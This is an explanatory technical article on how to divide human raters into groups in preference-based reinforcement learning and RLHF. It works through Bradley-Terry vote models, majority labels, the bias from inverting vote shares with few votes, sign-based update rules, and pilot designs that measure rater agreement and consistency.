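# Dividing human raters into groups in preference-based reinforcement learning

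## What is divided, and what each division costs

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, from human judgments about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. Very few people could define a good summary of an article in code, for example, though most can pick the better of two summaries. Preference-based methods use people's choices in place of the rule. When the agent is a language model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

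A rater, also called an annotator, labeler, worker or panelist, is a person who makes these choices. The pool is all the raters available to a designer. The designer can have all of them judge the same comparisons, or divide them into groups that judge different comparisons in parallel. Dividing the pool yields more comparisons per day but fewer judgments on each, which affects how fast the agent learns, how accurate each label is and how far the agent's updates stray from the right direction.

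### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks with a loop of three processes. The agent's policy, a network that picks an action in each situation, acts in its environment and produces trajectories, which are records of what the agent observed and did. The program cuts short clips from the trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person marks one clip as better, or marks the two as equal or impossible to compare. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its parameters so that its scores fit all the choices so far, and the policy trains on those scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. The updated policy then produces new clips to compare. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. About an hour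 of feedback was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip.

A pair is the two trajectories, or two language-model answers, that a rater compares. A vote is one rater's judgment of one pair. A round is one cycle of collecting votes and updating the policy.

Commercial projects move more slowly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) describes vendors that deliver preference data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The early batches are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the data improve the model. Language models can now also produce preference labels cheaply, but Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage that is hard for competitors to copy.

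The loop can also run without a reward model. The algorithm in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) adds a small random change to the policy's parameters. The current and perturbed policies both produce trajectories, and several raters vote on each pair. The algorithm uses the votes to estimate how much better or worse the perturbed policy is, then moves the parameters toward the perturbed policy if it is better and away from it if it is worse. This is called a zeroth-order policy gradient because it needs only comparisons between policies, and no derivatives.

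When several raters judge the same pair, the designer must decide how to combine their votes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this as a separate step of the pipeline and notes two options: passing on a single verdict, such as the majority's, or the percentage of votes on each side. The percentage keeps more information, and some learning rules depend on it.

### From a reward gap to a vote

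Any of these loops needs an account of how votes relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each behaviour has a hidden reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

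The link function turns a reward gap into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic curve above, but other rising curves are possible, and the theory in Zhang and Ying allows for them. A designer can also invert the link function to infer the reward gap from raters' preferences. With the logistic curve, if a share p of the raters prefers A, the implied gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a share of 73% implies a gap of about 1.

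Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed votes most probable, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that votes can only identify differences in reward. Adding 5 to every reward, for example, changes none of the probabilities, so no number of votes could reveal it.

Under this model, even attentive raters vote against the better behaviour 27% of the time when the gap is 1. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because human error does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other.

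### Counting the votes

Four quantities describe how a project spends its raters' time. G is the number of groups working in parallel, N is the number of pairs that one group judges in a round, M is the number of votes on each pair, and T is the number of rounds. For groups of equal size,

total votes = T × G × N × M

If every rater judges all of their group's pairs, M equals the group's size and there are G × M raters. For example, a pool might have 1,000 raters who each judge 1,000 pairs a round.

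| Groups (G) | Votes per pair (M) | Pairs per group (N) | Different pairs per round (G × N) | Votes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |

The pool of 1,000 raters and its division into five groups of 200 come from a simulation by Zhang and Ying. In every row, each rater does the same amount of work and the designer pays for a million votes. The agent's work grows with the number of groups. Each pair requires two trajectories, so the agent must produce 2,000 trajectories for one group and 50,000 for twenty-five.

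At three to five seconds a vote, a round of a million votes would take each rater 50 to 83 minutes if each cast 1,000. Zhang and Ying ran 1,000 rounds, or a billion votes, which was possible because their raters were software. In one set of robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons from a human rater for a whole training run.

Group size and votes per pair need not be equal. If each pair goes to only five members of a group of 200, M is 5 and a rater sees one in forty of the group's pairs. A designer can therefore lower M without dividing the raters into groups. The formula for total votes still holds, but G × M no longer gives the number of raters.

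### Why divide the pool

Designers divide raters to compare more pairs, to run several learners at once, or to collect preferences from distinct populations. These aims require different kinds of groups, so a division that serves one may not help with another.

Coverage matters because votes on a pair mostly give information about that pair, while a reward model has to predict preferences for behaviour that no rater has seen. A zeroth-order method has a related difficulty because it compares two policies through samples of their trajectories, and some trajectories are better than others by chance. Zhang and Ying treat the reward gap within one pair as a random draw around the true difference between the policies. A thousand votes on a single pair would measure that one draw very precisely, but the designer would know nothing about the other draws. Coverage doesn't require fixed groups, since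 sending each pair to a few raters from anywhere in the pool would give the same coverage.

Parallel learners use separate groups of raters so that they do not have to wait for the same people. One learner can try a change to one block of the policy's parameters while another tries a change to a different block, and each needs raters to judge the outcome. Zhang and Ying divide a fixed pool for this purpose. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) considers learners on separate devices, each with its own local panel. Every additional learner there brings additional raters, so G rises while M stays the same. This is much better than having a fixed pool of 1,000 raters, where each new learner leaves fewer votes for the others.

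Coverage and parallel learning both treat raters as interchangeable, which they sometimes are not. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, argue that the usual assumption that raters have similar preferences fails in most practical settings. They clustered raters by their preferences on a dataset of Reddit summaries and trained a separate reward model for each cluster, which improved the models' win rates. One dataset is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that averaging all raters together can discard useful information.

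Whether a designer should care about such differences depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designer's judgment to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to settle a question as representatives of the public. A minority with different preferences is probably wrong about what the designer wants if raters stand in for the designer, but it has a claim to be heard if they represent the public. In that case, Coyne suggests that the designer may need to weight votes by group membership.

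### What division costs

The most visible drawback of dividing raters is noisier labels. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, the share of raters who prefer the better behaviour should be 73%. The typical error in that share is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 independent votes, 3.1 points with 200, and 7 points with 40. Noise is a bigger problem when the behaviours are close in reward. With a gap of 0.1, the expected share is only 52.5%, and the typical error with 40 votes is about 8 points, far more than the 2.5 points separating that share from an even split. These figures somewhat overstate the large group's precision, because raters who share an error supply fewer effective votes (the number of independent votes that would be equally precise) than their headcount.

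Noise of this kind tends to average out over many pairs, but bias in the update does not. The bias comes from applying the inverse of the link function to a share based on few votes. Suppose that two pairs both have a true gap of 1, and that by chance the better behaviour gets 63% of the votes on one and 83% on the other. The average share is the correct 73%, but 63% converts to a gap of 0.53 and 83% to a gap of 1.59, which average 1.06. The conversion becomes steeper as the share approaches 100%, so the overestimate on one pair is larger than the underestimate on the other. Chance errors of this size are common with about 20 votes per pair, and adding thousands of pairs with 20 votes each would not remove the excess.

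The problem is worse with very few votes, because raters are often unanimous and a share of 100% converts to an infinite gap. Zhang and Ying therefore clip the shares just short of 0 and 1. Their update then multiplies the remaining error by the number of parameters divided by the size of the perturbation, and they attribute the poorer final policies of their more finely divided runs to this bias. A reward model fitted by likelihood never converts the share on a single pair, so it can learn from pairs with one vote each.

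Another problem has little to do with the number of votes. When different groups judge different material, the designer may mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between behaviours. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example in which medical experts ask a language model about niche topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Untrained users ask other questions and have other tastes. In the terms of causal inference, expertise is a confounder, because it influences both which answers a person judges and how the person judges them. A reward model that ignores expertise could learn that people in general prefer jargon, when the preference is particular to experts. If the designer assigns prompts at random, expertise still affects the votes but no longer determines which prompts each person sees.

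A group that is harsh on everything does not do this damage, because a vote compares two behaviours and the harshness cancels out. Differences in taste and attention do not cancel out. Suppose one group answers at random a tenth of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. On a pair with a gap of 1, its members will choose the better behaviour 71% of the time, and a designer who doesn't correct for the random answers will infer a gap of 0.89. If a fully attentive group judges equally good work by another learner, the careless group's learner will appear to have improved by 11% less. More votes from the careless group would only make the designer more confident in the wrong figure.

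### The order of decisions

The designer has to choose the learning rule first, because it determines whether a pair with only a few votes is useful or misleading. The designer then needs to measure how noisy the votes are, how much the raters really disagree, and how much of their error they share. These measurements show how much another vote on the same pair would help, so the designer can choose between collecting more pairs and collecting more votes per pair.

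It makes sense only then to ask whether several parallel learners should share one panel or each have their own, and how many comparisons to collect before each update. The designer next assigns raters to groups, then chooses a rule for combining the groups' answers and a way to detect a bad split. A designer who starts with a convenient number of groups, such as one per available machine, fixes the number of votes per pair by division, without knowing whether that number is enough.

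## Deciding what the learning rule needs from each comparison

A learning rule can use the votes on a pair in four ways. It can fit a reward model to every vote, keep only the majority's choice, convert the share of votes into an estimate of the reward gap, or add up the votes and act only on which policy won. The number of votes each pair needs (M) depends on which way the designer picks. Fitting a reward model and acting on the winner can both work with one vote per pair. A majority label improves slowly as M grows, and there is no natural minimum for M. Converting the share usually takes tens of votes per pair and sometimes hundreds, and using too few can move the policy in the wrong direction.

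In the formulas below, p is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and d is the reward gap between A and B. The calculations treat the votes on a pair as independent, so they overstate the benefit of extra votes when raters share errors.

### Fitting a reward model

When a designer fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, a pair on which k of the M votes favour A adds this amount to the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the votes:

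k ln p + (M − k) ln(1 − p)

Every vote for A adds ln p and every vote for B adds ln(1 − p), so five votes on one pair count the same as five separate comparisons of the same two answers. The formula works even when M is 1. A designer can store just the share of votes for A and the total number of votes without losing anything the formula needs.

One vote per pair is enough only because the reward model uses the same parameters for every answer. If it had a separate reward for each answer, and each answer appeared in one pair with one vote, the best fit would make the gap between each winner and loser infinite. Liu, Shi and Sun show how sharing parameters avoids this in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer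 cites a source, and raters cast one vote on each of 1,000 pairs where only one answer cites a source. If 731 votes go to the answer with a source, the fitted weight is 1.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a typical answer in a language-model project appears in only one comparison, so a dataset has half as many comparisons as answers. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, which would take at least on the order of n log n comparisons for n answers. The paper contrasts this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. An arena can score each model directly, but a reward model has to predict scores from features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do so from sparse comparisons, and that its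 estimates of reward differences approach the true ones as the data grow. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the network's input, a numerical summary of the text, and that training gets close to the best possible fit.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the same analysis that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in reward. The error in an estimated reward gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability multiplied by 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. That multiplier is 4 for an evenly matched pair, 21 when 95% of raters would prefer the same answer and 101 when 99% would.

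### Taking the majority

Many projects reduce the votes on each pair to a single label. If each rater picks the better item with probability p, and M is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(M, k) p^k (1 − p)^(M − k), summed from k = (M + 1)/2 to M

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of M. At p = 0.6, one vote is right 60% of the time, the majority of three votes 64.8% and the majority of five 68.3%. Reaching 90% takes 41 votes. Easier pairs improve faster. With a reward gap of 1, where p is 0.73, three votes give 82% and five give 88%. An even number of votes is a waste if a coin toss settles ties, because the second vote adds nothing to the first and the fourth adds nothing to the third. And if most raters get a pair wrong, a larger majority makes the label worse. At p = 0.4, the label is right 40% of the time with one vote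 and 31.7% with five.

A majority label discards the margin, so a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote produce the same label, although the first is much stronger evidence of a large gap. The loss can be measured with Fisher information, which determines how precisely a quantity can be estimated from given data. At p = 0.6, the majority label of five votes keeps about 66% of the separate votes' information about the gap. At p = 0.9 it keeps only about an eighth, because nearly every such pair gets the same label whether the true gap is 2 or 4.

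In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) work out how using majority labels instead of individual votes affects a logistic regression. Their theory covers labels in general and applies to the simple reward model above if the features are the differences between two answers. When the assumed link function is right, the variance of the fitted direction (the relative weights of the features) falls in proportion to 1/M with every vote, but only 1/√M with majority labels. Going from 4 votes per pair to 16 would cut the variance to about a quarter in the first case and about half in the second. These rates hold for large samples with normally distributed features and raters who all apply the same underlying criterion. Cheng and colleagues also tested the predictions on two real datasets and a large semi-synthetic one. The models trained on majority labels gave unreliable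 probabilities and made more classification errors.

The probabilities go wrong because a majority vote picks the more popular option more often than a single rater does. Wang and colleagues describe a panel's majority vote as having its own link function, which gets steeper as the panel grows and approaches a step function. A reward model that treats the majority label as one rater's vote will therefore overstate the gaps in reward. If each rater picks one option with probability 0.6, the true gap is 0.41, but a model trained on the majority of five votes would infer a gap of 0.77. With 25 votes per pair, the model would overstate the gaps on close pairs about fourfold.

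An inflated scale does no harm if the designer only needs to rank answers. But language models are usually trained by balancing the learned reward against a penalty for moving far from a reference model, and there the scale matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a designer who raised M without raising the penalty would get a policy that moves further from the reference.

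### Inverting the vote share

The zeroth-order policy gradient of Zhang and Ying inverts the link function on each pair's vote share and averages the resulting gaps over the pairs. The curve of the inverse biases this estimate, and a Taylor expansion gives the size of the error. For the logistic link, the inverse is g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Its second derivative is (2p − 1) / (p²(1 − p)²), and the variance of the share is p(1 − p) / M. The first-order term averages to zero, so the leading error is half the second derivative times the variance:

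bias ≈ (2p − 1) / (2M p(1 − p))

The bias is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so the estimate exaggerates the gap in both cases. The bias is zero for an evenly matched pair. For a true gap of 1, it is about 0.06 with 20 votes, 0.03 with 40 and 0.006 with 200.

This approximation holds only when the losing side gets several votes on average. At p = 0.95 the true gap is 2.94, and the formula gives a bias of 0.24 with 40 votes. But 13% of such pairs would get a unanimous vote from 40 raters, and the estimate then depends on where the algorithm clips the share. Without clipping, the variance of the estimate would not be finite. If the algorithm clips at 0.001, so that every share lies between 0.001 and 0.999, a unanimous vote counts as a gap of ln(0.999 / 0.001), or 6.9. The actual bias is then about 0.5, twice what the formula gives.

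The choice of limit matters most when M is small. Five raters who each prefer the better behaviour with probability 0.73 will all vote for it about 21% of the time, and the algorithm will then record a gap of 6.9 when the true gap is 1. A tighter limit such as 0.05 would reduce this exaggeration, but it would count every gap above 2.9 as 2.9. In their theory, Zhang and Ying set the limit so that a unanimous vote counts as the largest gap the task allows. This avoids cutting off any real gap but makes unanimous votes from small groups very misleading.

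Their general bound on the bias shrinks as 1/√M, up to a logarithmic factor, which is slower than the 1/M in the formula above. The two results are compatible because the bound is a worst case that covers many link functions. Their convergence theorem also requires M to be at least on the order of H², where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Their simulated grid world has 20 steps, which suggests roughly 400 votes per pair, although the theorem does not specify the constant.

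In practice, the algorithm worked with fewer votes than the theory requires. When the grid world experiment used 100 votes per pair instead of 1,000, the average return of the final policy fell from 2.13 to 2.02 for one version of the algorithm and rose from 1.90 to 2.16 for the other, with margins of error of about 0.09. Performance also fluctuated more during training with 100 votes. This is decent evidence that the theoretical requirement is too strict for that task, but 100 votes is still far more than most projects collect on a pair.

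### When too few votes reverse the answer

The bias can exaggerate an improvement, but it can also make a worse policy look better. Suppose policy A beats policy B by 1 in 75% of pairs and loses by 6 in the other 25%. For example, a walking robot might usually move a little faster under A than under B but sometimes fall over. The mean gap is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 6 = −0.75, so B is better on average.

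A single rater still favours A 54.9% of the time on average, with probability 0.731 on the pairs A wins and 0.0025 on the pairs A loses. The table shows the expected estimate when the algorithm trims shares at 0.001 and inverts them.

| Votes per pair (M) | Estimate where A wins by 1 | Estimate where A loses by 6 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.19 | −6.87 | +0.68 |
| 3 | +2.75 | −6.86 | +0.35 |
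| 5 | +2.01 | −6.84 | −0.20 |
| 10 | +1.30 | −6.79 | −0.73 |
| 20 | +1.08 | −6.71 | −0.87 |
| 100 | +1.01 | −6.38 | −0.84 |
| 1,000 | +1.00 | −6.13 | −0.78 |
| No limit | +1.00 | −6.00 | −0.75 |

With one vote, every estimate is either +6.9 or −6.9, whatever the size of the real gap. The average is then a rescaled win rate, which is positive because A wins more votes than it loses. Using too few votes has changed the objective from average reward to the chance of winning a vote. Adding pairs does not correct this. With 1,000 pairs and one vote on each, the estimate would be +0.68 with a typical error of 0.22, so the designer would be fairly sure, wrongly, that A has the higher average reward.

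The estimate first has the correct sign at M = 5. It then overshoots −0.75 before settling, because nearly all the pairs that A loses by 6 get a unanimous vote, which counts as 6.9 until the group is large enough to include an occasional dissenter.

Majority labels get worse here as the groups grow. The majority favours A on 55% of pairs with one vote and 66% with five, and the share approaches 75% as more votes are added. Larger groups identify the winner of each pair more reliably, but the label still doesn't record the margin.

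A reward model can avoid the problem with single votes if it can distinguish the two kinds of pair. If its features show whether the robot fell, it can learn from many pairs that a fall lowers the reward by about 6, and its predicted rewards will then average correctly. If its only feature is which policy produced the trajectory, it will fit a gap of ln(0.549 / 0.451), or +0.20 in favour of A. More votes per pair will not change this gap, because the likelihood pools them all.

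The reversal requires a lopsided mix of gaps, such as frequent small gains and rare large losses, and gaps large enough for the link function to flatten out. If every gap in the example were a tenth of the size, A would win by 0.1 or lose by 0.6, and a single rater would favour it 48.2% of the time, which correctly ranks A as the worse policy. This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so the average vote share follows the average reward. The reversal is also not a concern if chance barely affects the outcomes, since the same policy then wins every pair.

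Some designers may be happy to maximize the chance of winning, for instance if they will judge their language model by how often people prefer its answers to a competitor's. Others need only the order of the answers to a given prompt, for instance to pick the best of several. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model is good enough for this purpose if it preserves the true ranking, even if it stretches or compresses the gaps. The gaps matter when choosing between policies with uncertain outcomes, because compressing a loss of 6 into a loss of 1 would make the robot that falls over look better, even though the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

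### Using only the sign

The fourth option finds which policy is better without measuring the gap. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) compares the perturbed policy with the current one on several pairs and adds up the results. It then moves the parameters a preset distance, toward the perturbed policy if that policy won the majority and away from it otherwise. One vote per pair is enough because the algorithm needs only the overall winner. It also avoids the bias that a curved inverse would create, and it needs no trimming.

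With M = 1 and one pair compared per round, each round yields a single vote, so the trimmed and inverted share can take only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. Inverting the share is then equivalent to a sign rule whose step size depends on an arbitrary trimming limit.

The sign rule gets the reversed example wrong. It would choose A because A gets 54.9% of the votes, and extra votes or pairs would only make that choice more certain. Zhang and Ying describe this as a limit on distinguishability, meaning that when two policies are close enough in average reward, votes on their trajectories may not show which is better. The limit shrinks if raters judge batches of trajectories. In the example, a rater who saw two trajectories from each policy and compared their average rewards would favour A only 44% of the time, so batches of two are already enough for the rule to choose correctly.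 Zhang and Ying caution that people may be unable to average a large batch accurately.

*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) gives a related limit for a rule that updates after each noisy comparison. The paper's upper bound on the remaining error has one part that shrinks with the number of rounds and another that depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which more rounds do not reduce. An upper bound doesn't prove that the error persists, and the rule did converge in the paper's test, a control problem with one parameter and little noise. The error would persist for the falling robot, though, because the average verdict is wrong in the same way in every round.

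### Assuming the wrong link function

Inverting the share works only if the designer knows the link function, and there is no strong reason to expect the logistic one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the logistic curve assumes about raters. Each rater has a fixed but biased opinion of both answers, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, while a normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, called the probit. On this account, asking the same rater twice would produce the same answer, so the M votes on a pair need to come from M people.

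A wrong link distorts large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the true link is a straight line, with p = 0.5 + d/4 up to a maximum of 1, while the designer assumes the logistic curve. A gap of 0.5 gives a share of 62.5%, which the designer converts to a gap of 0.51. A gap of 1 becomes 1.10, and a gap of 1.9 becomes 3.66. These figures assume an unlimited number of votes, so a larger group would not correct the errors.

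Zhang and Ying tested this kind of mismatch on two simulated robots, one that runs (HalfCheetah) and one that hops (Hopper). Software raters used either a logistic or a linear link, but the inverting algorithm always assumed a logistic one. The table gives the average return of the final policies over 50 runs.

| Robot | Learning rule | Logistic raters | Linear raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Inverting the share | 1,734 | 1,346 |
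| HalfCheetah | Sign only | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | Inverting the share | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | Sign only | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the assumed link was right, inverting the share did somewhat better than the sign rule on HalfCheetah and about the same on Hopper. With linear raters, the inverting rule lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while the sign rule lost about 50 on each. Changing the link also changes how noisy the votes are, but both rules were tested with the same raters, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

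Zhang and Ying attribute the losses to step size. They argue that the inverting algorithm finds the right direction but overshoots, because the distance it moves varies in a way the designer can't control. The direction is right for any single pair, because every rising link function that equals one half at a gap of zero gives the same answer about which item is better. Their explanation is also reasonable for their robots, whose movements are mostly deterministic. But the direction can be wrong when gaps are averaged over pairs. Suppose the true link is the straight line above, and A loses by 1 in 70% of pairs and wins by 1.9 in the other 30%. The mean gap is −0.13, but a designer who assumes the logistic curve will estimate +0.33, however many votes they collect. The sign rule gets this case right, because A receives only 46.8% of the votes.

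A wrong link also harms reward models, though perhaps not by much when the curves are similar. In their grid-world experiments, Zhang and Ying gave some raters a Weibull link, under which the order of presentation matters. A trajectory that is better by 1 gets 71% of the votes in one position and 75% in the other. A standard method that fitted a logistic reward model to these votes reached an average return of 1.72, compared with 1.80 when the raters were logistic. The difference is within the margins of error.

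Cheng and colleagues find that when the link is wrong, or differs from rater to rater, adding votes per pair stops reducing the variance of a model fitted to all of them. A model fitted to majority labels keeps improving, at its slower rate of 1/√M. This gives a designer with many votes on each pair and little confidence in the logistic curve a reason to train on majority labels, if they can tolerate reward gaps on the wrong scale.

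## Measuring noise, disagreement and shared error in the pool

The calculations so far assumed that the designer knows how often a rater picks the better item, and that raters of the same pair err independently. The designer can check both assumptions with a pilot before fixing group sizes. The pilot needs a few hundred pairs with about ten raters per pair, and each rater should see some pairs twice.

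For example, 30 raters drawn at random from the pool could each judge 100 of 300 pairs, which gives every pair ten votes, and then judge 30 of their pairs again. The pilot would collect 3,900 votes. Raters comparing paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) typically took 21 to 28 seconds per pair. At that speed, each rater in the pilot would work for 45 minutes to an hour.

### Setting up the pilot

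Public data can seldom replace a pilot, because few datasets keep several people's separate votes on the same pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes two attempts to use existing datasets, which failed because PRISM has only one rater per conversation and HelpSteer2 gives combined scores without identifying the raters.

The pairs should be a random sample of those used in training. Raters agree more on easy pairs, so a pilot with unusually clear pairs would overstate how much the pool agrees. Selecting pairs for high agreement may also harm the reward model. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, ahead of the one trained only on the comparisons with the highest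 agreement. The model trained on those with the lowest agreement was the least accurate.

Repeated pairs should be spaced well apart, and the two answers should swap sides. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* gave each rater 30 repeated pairs, with at least ten other pairs between a pair and its repeat. A rater who always picks the answer on the left looks perfectly consistent unless the sides swap, in which case their choice changes on every repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar two answers were, used swapped repeats and also included pairs of identical answers to catch raters who weren't reading. In a preference pilot, identical answers would reveal a habit of picking one side.

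If raters can mark two answers as equal, the designer should record ties separately. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared the same research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite sides 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person saw a difference and the other did not.

Some pairs may get too few votes unless the designer controls the order in which raters receive them. In a human study for *L2-Bench* (2026), only 60% of items reached the target of three raters. The paper recommends releasing items in batches and opening a new batch only when every item in the last one has enough ratings.

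### Agreement between raters

The agreement rate, a, is the chance that two raters of the same pair cast the same vote. If k of the M votes on a pair favour A, the share of rater couples who agree is

[k(k − 1) + (M − k)(M − k − 1)] / [M(M − 1)]

A 9–1 split gives 80%, and a 7–3 split gives 53%. The average over all the pairs estimates a.

Recent preference datasets mostly report agreement rates between 60% and 80%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed most on law and regulation and least on the arts. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples, compared with 60% to 75% elsewhere. Rates vary partly because some comparisons are closer than others. Gooding and Mansoor describe an older summarization dataset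 where researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest.

Many papers report Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the designer randomizes the sides, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement rate, so kappa adds no information beyond a. Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one person approved all 200 items in a quality check and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero because chance agreement was also 99.5%.

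### Consistency of each rater

Two raters can disagree because they have different tastes, or because one or both would answer differently on another day. Repeated pairs distinguish these cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even a careful rater changes their answer with probability δ/2. The chance that the rater gives the same answer twice is then

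s = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If a rater gives the same answer on 80% of repeated pairs, η(1 − δ) is 0.6. Repeats alone don't show whether the rater is careful on 60% of pairs and completely steady on those (δ = 0), or careful on 75% with δ = 0.2.

With 30 repeats, the typical error in s is about 7 percentage points, so the designer can spot only the worst individuals. For the whole pool, 900 repeats reduce the error to about 1.3 points. An expert could instead check each rater's votes, but Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked votes per rater on three of the four datasets they studied. Most pairs in those datasets were close, so even a careful rater would often disagree with the expert.

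In two studies, raters changed about a third of their answers when they judged the same comparisons again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged 75 comparisons again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and were less consistent when their original preference was slight. *Video2World* (2026) included unannounced repeats within a session, and raters were consistent on 8 of 12, though this is a tiny sample.

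Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model describes raters with fixed opinions. Such raters would give the same answer each time they were asked the same question, so these figures are evidence against that account.

The format of the question also changes raters' judgments. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters label 720 items. Two raters judged each item twice, scoring the answers separately and choosing between them, in either order. When choosing, the two raters picked the same answer 59% of the time. A rater's own choices matched the preferences implied by their scores only 60% of the time. Most items that divided raters in one format did not divide them in the other, although two raters per item are too few to identify divisive items reliably. A pilot should therefore use the interface and instructions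 that the real project will use.

### Dividing up the variance

Together, a and s show how much of the variation in votes comes from the pairs and how much from the raters. A vote for the answer on the left counts as 1 and a vote for the other as 0, so if each side wins half the time, the variance of a vote is 0.25. Two votes by different raters on the same pair differ with probability 1 − a, so the variance within a pair is (1 − a)/2. Two votes by the same rater on the same pair differ with probability 1 − s, so the part of that variance that comes from raters' own inconsistency is (1 − s)/2. The rest of the variance within a pair comes from consistent differences between raters, and the rest of the 0.25 comes from differences between pairs.

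| Source of variation | Formula | Value if a = 71.4% and s = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between pairs | (a − 1/2)/2 | 0.107 |
| Lasting differences between raters | (s − a)/2 | 0.043 |
| Inconsistency of each rater | (1 − s)/2 | 0.100 |

In this example, the variance between pairs is 0.107 and the variance between votes on one pair is 0.143. To compare two policies, the designer should code votes by policy instead of by side. If the newer policy wins a share m of all votes, the variance between pairs is m(1 − m) − (1 − a)/2. At m = 0.6, this variance would be 0.097.

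If s is close to a, this suggests that raters are interchangeable and their disagreement is mostly noise. If s is much higher than a, raters hold different, stable opinions, which matters when assigning them to groups. The designer needs repeated judgments to distinguish these cases. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by language models, and therefore measures every combination three times. When some raters judge many more pairs than others, the designer can estimate the components of variation with a crossed random-effects model, which gives each pair and each rater its own random term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses such a model to predict the error of untried designs.

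### Testing the assumed model of preference

The pilot can test the link function if raters judge all three pairings in some sets of three answers to the same prompt. Suppose 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and 88% should prefer A to C. With ten votes, the typical error is 10 percentage points, so one set is weak evidence, but a consistent mismatch over 30 sets would be good evidence against the logistic curve. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for a whole dataset of comparisons.

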